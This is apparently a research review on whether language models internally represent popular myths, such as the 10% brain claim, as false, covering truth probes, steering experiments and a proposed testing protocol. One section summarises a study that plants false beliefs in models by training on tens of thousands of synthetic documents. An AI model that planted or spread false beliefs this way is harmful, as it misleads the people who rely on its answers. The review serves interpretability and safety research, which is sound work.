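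There are two reasons to be careful with the results on flattering answers. A user who claims to be an expert might give the model a reason to change its answer, in which case the new answer isn't really a lie. The joint probe's training set also included every kind of data, so its success doesn't show that it would work on a new kind, such as myths. A tester should include myths about some subjects in the training set and test the probe on myths about others.

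The same study suggests a better way to compare directions. The ordinary cosine gives equal weight to every dimension of the hidden state, including thousands in which the states hardly vary. The researchers instead used

similarity = (*w*₁ᵀ Σ *w*₂) / √[(*w*₁ᵀ Σ *w*₁)(*w*₂ᵀ Σ *w*₂)]

Here *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the two directions, and Σ describes how the hidden states in the test data vary. This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. An ordinary cosine near zero is therefore fairly weak evidence that two signals are separate. This applies to the direction Sturgeon and colleagues found for claims people of the era believed, and to the TruthfulQA direction of Armstrong and colleagues, which is nearly at right angles to their directions for ordinary knowledge.

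Transfer is also difficult when the model has written the statements itself. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, built more realistic test sets, including true and false statements based on a model's own answers to questions. Their tests on two open models only partly confirmed earlier findings about truth signals, and probes still had trouble with the model-generated statements. Testers usually want to know about the myths a model actually writes rather than sentences from a template.

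### False answers that look like facts inside the model

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned, not whether the result is true. This is the strongest reason to expect myths to be hard for probes. To adapt their example, a model that has learned a strong link between Barack Obama and Chicago may correctly say that he lived there and wrongly say that he was born there. Both answers come from the same link, so their hidden states could be very similar.

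Researchers asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to complete 12,293 factual sentences. To classify each wrong answer, they blocked attention from the subject of the sentence, such as "Barack Obama", and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they counted the error as associated, meaning that it relied on what the model had learned about the subject. Otherwise they counted it as unassociated.

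The table shows the AUROC for telling each kind of error from correct answers. The last row is the hidden state's AUROC minus the answer probability's.

| Signal | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Advantage of the hidden state | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

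Probes easily detected unassociated errors but were unreliable on associated ones. Associated errors were also more common for well-known subjects. They made up 14% of Llama's answers about the subjects with the most Wikipedia page views and 1% of its answers about those with the fewest.

A popular myth, such as the claim that people use only 10% of their brains, is very likely to be an associated error, because it comes from a strong learned link between "brain" and "10%" rather than from a lack of information. If Cheang and colleagues are right about what hidden states reflect, a probe might score the myth as true because the model recalled it easily.

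Associated errors resemble facts partly because the researchers selected errors that relied on the subject at least as much as a typical correct answer does. They acknowledge this for their measurements of attention. Changing the hidden states of the subject and the last token instead gave the same pattern, so selection probably doesn't explain all of the similarity. An AUROC of 0.69 is also above chance, so the hidden states carried some information about which associated answers were wrong.

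That information may concern the model's own recall or just the kind of question. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) used hidden states from the question to predict whether a model would answer correctly. Hidden states from a different model usually predicted this about as well, because models tend to get the same questions right. On factual questions where two models differed, a model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5%, but they had no advantage in maths.

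A probe could predict that a model will repeat a myth by detecting the kind of question most models get wrong. The obvious control is to train another probe on a different model's hidden states and see whether it also predicts the first model's errors.

### Squaring this with TruthfulQA

The results on associated errors seem to conflict with the large advantage that probes have on TruthfulQA. Part of the conflict disappears when probes are compared with the model's output in both cases, because a probe can have its largest advantage over that output on the questions where the probe is least reliable. Armstrong and colleagues compared a direction in the hidden states with the model's own choice of answer. In Cheang and colleagues' data, the hidden state also had its largest advantage over the answer's probability on associated errors, as the bottom row of the table shows. The probes did worse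 there than on other errors, but the probabilities were no better than guessing.

This doesn't explain why probes do so well on TruthfulQA in absolute terms. In one model, Cho and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of 0.95 on it, far above 0.69. There are at least three possible reasons.

A probe's results may depend on where it reads the hidden state. Cheang and colleagues read it at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written its answer, so the probe had to predict a mistake. Armstrong and colleagues used a direction that scores each possible answer after the model has read it. Judging a completed claim may well be easier than predicting a mistake, and Orgad and colleagues found that the truth signal is strongest at the answer tokens.

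People also write about famous myths in order to correct them. Many articles say that the 10% claim is false, but few say that Obama wasn't born in Chicago. A model could therefore have stored the myth as false without storing the same about the ordinary error. If so, Cheang and colleagues would be right about most well-associated errors, and debunked myths would be an exception.

The most mundane explanation is the wording of the answers. TruthfulQA's answers contain many hedges and negations, and a probe trained on some of its questions could use these as clues on the others. The answers in Cheang and colleagues' data are mostly names, which contain no hedges or negations.

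An experiment could separate these explanations by comparing debunked myths with ordinary errors that a model repeats with equal confidence. The tester would write all the statements in a similar style, then read the hidden states before the answer and at the end of the completed claim.

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The reading point matters | Probes do much better on both kinds of error at the end of the claim |
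| Corrections in the training text matter | Probes do better on debunked myths than on ordinary errors at the same reading point |
| The wording matters | The advantage on myths largely disappears once the wording is balanced |

The ordinary errors should include some that sound as natural as the myths, because an odd claim might be easy to reject for reasons unrelated to what the model has stored. The tester should also vary how often corrections of each myth appear in the training text, which is possible with open models whose developers have released their training data. If probes do better on myths that people correct more often, even when the model repeats them just as confidently, that would be good evidence that the model has learned something from the corrections that its answers don't reflect.

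## Testing whether the truth signal affects what the model says

A truth probe is a separate classifier that the model never runs. The hidden states could contain enough information for a probe to label a myth as false, even if the later layers that produce the answer don't use that information.

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, one for how popular a claim is and one for how true it is. For the answer "about 10%" the numbers are (3, −1), and for "nearly all" they are (1, 1). The model gives whichever answer has the higher score:

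score = popularity + *c* × truth

If *c* = 0, the myth outscores the correction 3 to 1 and the truth signal has no effect. If *c* = 0.5, the truth signal narrows the gap, but the myth still scores higher, 2.5 to 1.5. Both models repeat the myth, and a probe that reads the truth number works perfectly on both. To tell them apart, a researcher has to change that number and see whether the answer changes. Multiplying it by four makes no difference when *c* = 0. When *c* = 0.5, the myth then scores 1 and the correction scores 3, so the model gives the correction instead.

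### Four conditions for calling a signal a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose that a signal inside a model should meet four conditions to count as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A signal can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that the signal is right about claims the model should have learned, such as where Paris is. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. You start by assuming the speaker is right about whether it is raining, not about monetary policy. So a myth isn't a fair test of accuracy. If a signal is right about ordinary facts but marks the 10% claim as true, the model may have a false belief.

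The signal is coherent if it gives similar scores to claims with the same meaning, opposite scores to claims that contradict each other, and scores combined claims consistently with their parts. "We use only 10% of our brains" and "90% of the brain is never used" should score about the same. If the myth scores as false, "Paris is in France and we use only 10% of our brains" should too.

Uniformity means the same way of reading the signal works across subjects, so a probe that works on claims about brains should also work on claims about lightning. This condition is partly practical, because if every subject needed its own probe, researchers couldn't use the signal to find out how a model represents a claim about a new subject.

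Use means that the model relies on the signal when it produces text. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, it is raining and the model has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. A researcher shifts the hidden state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence it was using the signal. Similarly, a researcher could shift the hidden state for the 10% myth towards true and ask whether a surgeon could safely remove half of a healthy adult's brain. A model that uses the signal should become more likely to answer yes.

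Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a signal for "believed by most Westerners" could meet the accuracy and coherence conditions. Testing whether the model uses the signal doesn't completely solve this, because a model could also use that kind of signal to predict text. But a truth signal and a popularity signal should push answers about myths in opposite directions. Suppose a researcher finds a direction using ordinary facts and adds it while the model answers "How much of our brains do we use?" The answer should move away from 10% if the direction tracks truth and towards 10% if it tracks popularity. Either direction would improve answers about ordinary facts, so steering experiments need to include myths, as tests of probes do.

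The effect also depends on the role the model is playing. Herrmann and Levinstein note that true beliefs help both deceivers and honest speakers, though the two say different things. A model playing a self-help author might repeat the myth however a researcher changes its truth signal.

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested all four conditions with linear probes on hidden states and on the outputs of single attention heads. In large models, the probes were highly sensitive to truth, and steering along their directions reliably changed the models' behaviour. Training the probes on varied data gave directions that agreed across subjects, but coherence was only moderate. The results were particularly encouraging for single heads. Mendozza and Søgaard argue that the results support attributing beliefs to models under some philosophical accounts, such as minimal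 functionalism (functionalism defines a belief by the role it plays).

This is good evidence that models use signals related to truth. The moderate coherence is the main problem for testing myths, because one wording of a myth might score as true and another as false. Testers should therefore score several wordings and report how much the scores differ.

### Inference-time intervention

The best-known attempt to steer a model away from myths is now old. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, worked mainly with LLaMA 7B, an early base model, as follows:

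1. They ran 5,918 pairs of questions and answers from TruthfulQA through the model and saved each attention head's output at the last token.
2. They trained a probe on each head to separate true answers from false ones. Many heads were no better than guessing, but the best was right 83.3% of the time.
3. They chose the 48 heads with the most accurate probes.
4. For each of these heads, they found the difference-of-means direction from false answers to true ones.
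5. While the model wrote a new answer, they shifted the output of each chosen head along its direction at every token.

The size of the shift was

shift = *α* × *σ* × *θ*

Here *θ* is the direction, scaled to length 1, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along it. The strength *α* was usually 15, so the shift was large.

Li and colleagues report that the probe was 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's own answers. This gap probably overstates how much the model had learned but wasn't using. The probe only had to label a supplied answer as true or false, so guessing would score about 50%, whereas the model had to write an answer. Some of the probe's accuracy could also come from the wording of TruthfulQA's answers.

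The table shows scores in percent before and after the shift. Alpaca and Vicuna are chat models built from LLaMA 7B.

| Model | True | True and informative | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 31.6 → 49.1 | 30.5 → 43.5 | 25.7 → 25.9 |
| Alpaca | 32.7 → 66.6 | 32.5 → 65.1 | 27.8 → 31.9 |
| Vicuna | 55.6 → 88.6 | 51.5 → 74.0 | 33.3 → 38.9 |

These large improvements in written answers came on questions the researchers hadn't used to find the directions. Shifting LLaMA along random directions had almost no effect, so the choice of direction mattered. The TruthfulQA directions also raised LLaMA's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 35.7% to 40.2%.

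The score in the last column of the table barely changed. It measures how often the model gives a true answer a higher probability than any of the false ones, so it should have risen too if the shift had made LLaMA generally favour corrections over myths. The improvement in LLaMA's written answers may therefore come largely from how it begins or phrases them. Putting sample questions and answers in the prompt raised LLaMA's share of true and informative answers to 49.5%, more than the shift did, without changing its internals.

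The shift also had drawbacks. As Li and colleagues strengthened it, the model more often answered "I have no comment", which TruthfulQA counts as true. Vicuna's share of true answers rose by 33 points, but its share of true and informative answers rose by only 22.5. LLaMA also became worse at predicting ordinary web text, with its average loss rising from 2.16 to 2.48.

### Changing the facts or only the framing

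An informal experiment that an independent researcher posted on a forum in 2026 is another reason to check the phrasing. The researcher added a direction derived from TruthfulQA to the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B while the model wrote its answers. This changed the framing of the answers but never the facts in them. For example, one answer that had started bluntly with "The invention" instead started with "While Thomas Edison".

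The researcher also tried a direction from ordinary factual questions, and it didn't change the facts the model stated either. The steering method may therefore have been the problem. For instance, the shift could have been too weak or applied in the wrong layers. The results don't rule out that truth directions can change the facts a model states.

A direction that only adds "many people believe that" to a myth would make the answer true, because the model would be attributing the myth to people instead of endorsing it. To check for this, a tester should apply the same shift to questions about ordinary facts. If the model starts writing "Many people believe that Paris is in France", the direction is adding a hedge whether or not the claim is true. The tester should also count corrections, attributions and refusals to answer separately.

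*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found that narrow directions steer better than the general one, so a direction trained on other myths may work better than one trained on statements about cities.

Steering can also affect whether a model takes back an answer it has already given. In one set of experiments, shifting the hidden states towards "this answer is correct" suppressed retractions, while shifting them towards "incorrect" strongly encouraged the model to retract. After the shift towards "incorrect", the model also tended to continue past its answer and add information it could use to check it, such as a person's birthplace. The same method could test a model that has just answered "about 10%". If shifting its truth signal makes it correct itself, the signal affects more than the first few words of the response.

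### How deeply a model holds a claim

Researchers can also test how a claim affects a model's behaviour without steering. *Believe It or Not* is a useful comparison because the researchers planted the false claims themselves. They tried three methods on Llama 3.3 70B: stating the claim in a persuasive prompt, editing the model's weights directly, and training the model on about 40,000 generated documents that treated the claim as true. The 24 claims ranged from believable news to contradictions of basic science.

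One of the false claims was that cakes are usually baked at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers tested whether a model would reason from this claim by asking it for smart oven code or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. They tested whether it would stand by the claim by telling it that it had just been trained on something false, or by having another model argue against the claim for four turns. They also used truth probes to check whether the model's internal representation of the claim resembled those of known facts.

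Direct editing did badly throughout. With the persuasive prompt, the model reasoned from most of the claims, and an ordinary truth probe scored most of them as true, but the model often abandoned them when challenged. So a high probe score and sensible reasoning from a claim don't show that the model holds it deeply. Anyone who tests a myth by first giving the model an article that asserts it should include a challenge, as Sturgeon and colleagues did with their historical roles.

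Training on documents worked much better. Most of the claims persisted through both the challenges and the debate, and extra reasoning made little difference. In one example, Qwen 3 32B's response acknowledged that 350°F was common advice but still gave 450°F as the final answer.

Training did not make models consistently accept claims that contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse-cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticize a text that asserted it. A model could treat a myth the same way if it has stored both the myth as a common answer and the fact that it is false.

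A stricter probe, trained to pick out planted falsehoods in a smaller Llama model, missed all the claims about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. It detected the other two, but that doesn't prove that the model rejects them, because the probe seems to have relied partly on how normal the text sounded. The generated documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and articles that debunk myths may well too.

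The model generally adopted a false claim more firmly if it had assigned the claim a higher probability before training. That initial probability explained roughly 60% of the variation on most tests. Popular myths tend to sound plausible, so a model that had read only assertions of a myth would probably hold it firmly. If the model gives the myth up easily, it has probably also learned something that conflicts with it.

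Two further experiments in *Believe It or Not* are especially relevant to how models learn myths:

- **Disclaimers:** The researchers added a notice to every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. This weakened only the most blatant claims. The model could recognize the notice when asked about it, but training on the documents still planted the more plausible claims.
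- **Pretending:** They trained the model on chats in which the prompt called the claims false and told it to pretend they were true. When they removed that prompt, the model no longer endorsed the claims.

The result for disclaimers suggests that a brief warning may not stop a model from learning a myth as a fact. It doesn't show that debunking articles teach the myth, because the documents asserted the claim throughout, while a debunking article argues against it. The result for pretending gives some support to the idea that a model can store false claims separately from what it treats as true. The researchers think the model tied the false claims to the role it was told to play, which left its usual answers unaffected. Something similar could happen when a base model reads myths in text by unreliable speakers, although ordinary text doesn't come with an instruction to pretend. With documents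 instead of chats, the instruction made the model learn the claims less but didn't completely prevent it.

The models learned the claims about equally well whether the documents cited real institutions, invented ones or none at all. This is some evidence against the idea that models learn mainly from sources that look reliable, at least in short training runs where every document agrees.

### Words such as "false" in the middle layers

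Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, used a method that, unlike a truth probe, needs no labelled statements. A tool called the Jacobian lens translates a hidden state from a middle layer into the words it would tend to produce:

word scores = *U* · norm(*J* · *h*)

The matrix *J* approximates how a change in the middle-layer state *h* affects the final layer. The model's own last steps, norm and *U*, then turn the result into a score for each token. The researchers fitted *J* on 24 general texts.

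The researchers put a claim in the system prompt of an unmodified Qwen3 8B, in a section marked as facts, and read the hidden states just after the claim, before the user's turn. At each layer, they counted how many of the ten highest-scoring tokens were words such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. The count averaged 0.534 for false claims and 0.007 for true ones over layers 16 to 28, and it peaked for false claims at layer 24.

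The prompt presented the claims as facts and didn't ask whether they were true, so the model seems to register many falsehoods as it reads them. The method could be useful for studying myths, but the test claims weren't chosen for being popular, and many contradicted well-known facts. A popular myth might produce fewer of these words because it is familiar, or more because so many articles debunk it. Finding these words also doesn't show that the model uses this information in its answer, so the method can't replace steering.

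### Checks for one myth

Someone with an open model could test the 10% claim in this order:

1. **Ask in fresh chats.** Ask how much of our brains we use, whether the 10% claim is true, and what share of adults in a surveyed country believe it. Include a falsehood that hardly anyone believes, such as the one about livers.
2. **Score the claim.** Train a probe on other subjects, with true and false statements that are both popular and unpopular. Score several wordings of the myth and the correction, alone and after articles for and against the myth.
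3. **Read the middle layers.** Count words such as "false" after the myth, a little-known falsehood and a surprising truth of similar length.
4. **Steer in both directions.** Add and subtract the probe's difference-of-means direction while the model answers. Repeat this with random directions of the same length and with ordinary questions, and count changed facts separately from changed framing.
5. **Ask about consequences.** Without mentioning the myth, ask what share of a healthy brain a surgeon could remove without the patient losing any abilities. An answer near 90% follows from the myth.
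6. **Challenge the answer.** Have the model assert the myth in one chat and the correction in another, then push back equally hard on both.

If the model has stored the myth as both common and false, it should estimate the myth's popularity reasonably well while scoring the myth as false in every context. It should also reason from the correct fact in step 5 and defend the correction more firmly than the myth in step 6. It might still answer "about 10%" to the bare question.

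The strongest evidence against separate storage would be a myth that the model treats as a fact in every test. The probe would score the myth as true, the lens would find no more words such as "false" in the middle layers than it does for a true claim, and the model would reason from the myth and defend it when challenged. The tester should first confirm that the probe and the lens work on other myths that the model clearly rejects, because otherwise faulty tools might explain the result.

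If the myth's truth score followed whichever article came first while the scores of ordinary facts stayed the same, that would also count against separate storage. It would suggest that the model has no stable representation of whether the myth is true. Answers about the surgeon that changed with the article would suggest the same. If the model consistently rejects the myth but estimates that almost nobody believes it, it has stored the correction but not the fact that the myth is popular.

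A failed steering experiment is much weaker evidence. The model might store the myth as false but not use that information to answer the bare question, as in the example where *c* = 0, or the researcher might have shifted the wrong layer. If steering fails but the model still answers the surgeon question correctly, the next step is to steer it while it answers that question, when it is more likely to use what it has stored about brains.
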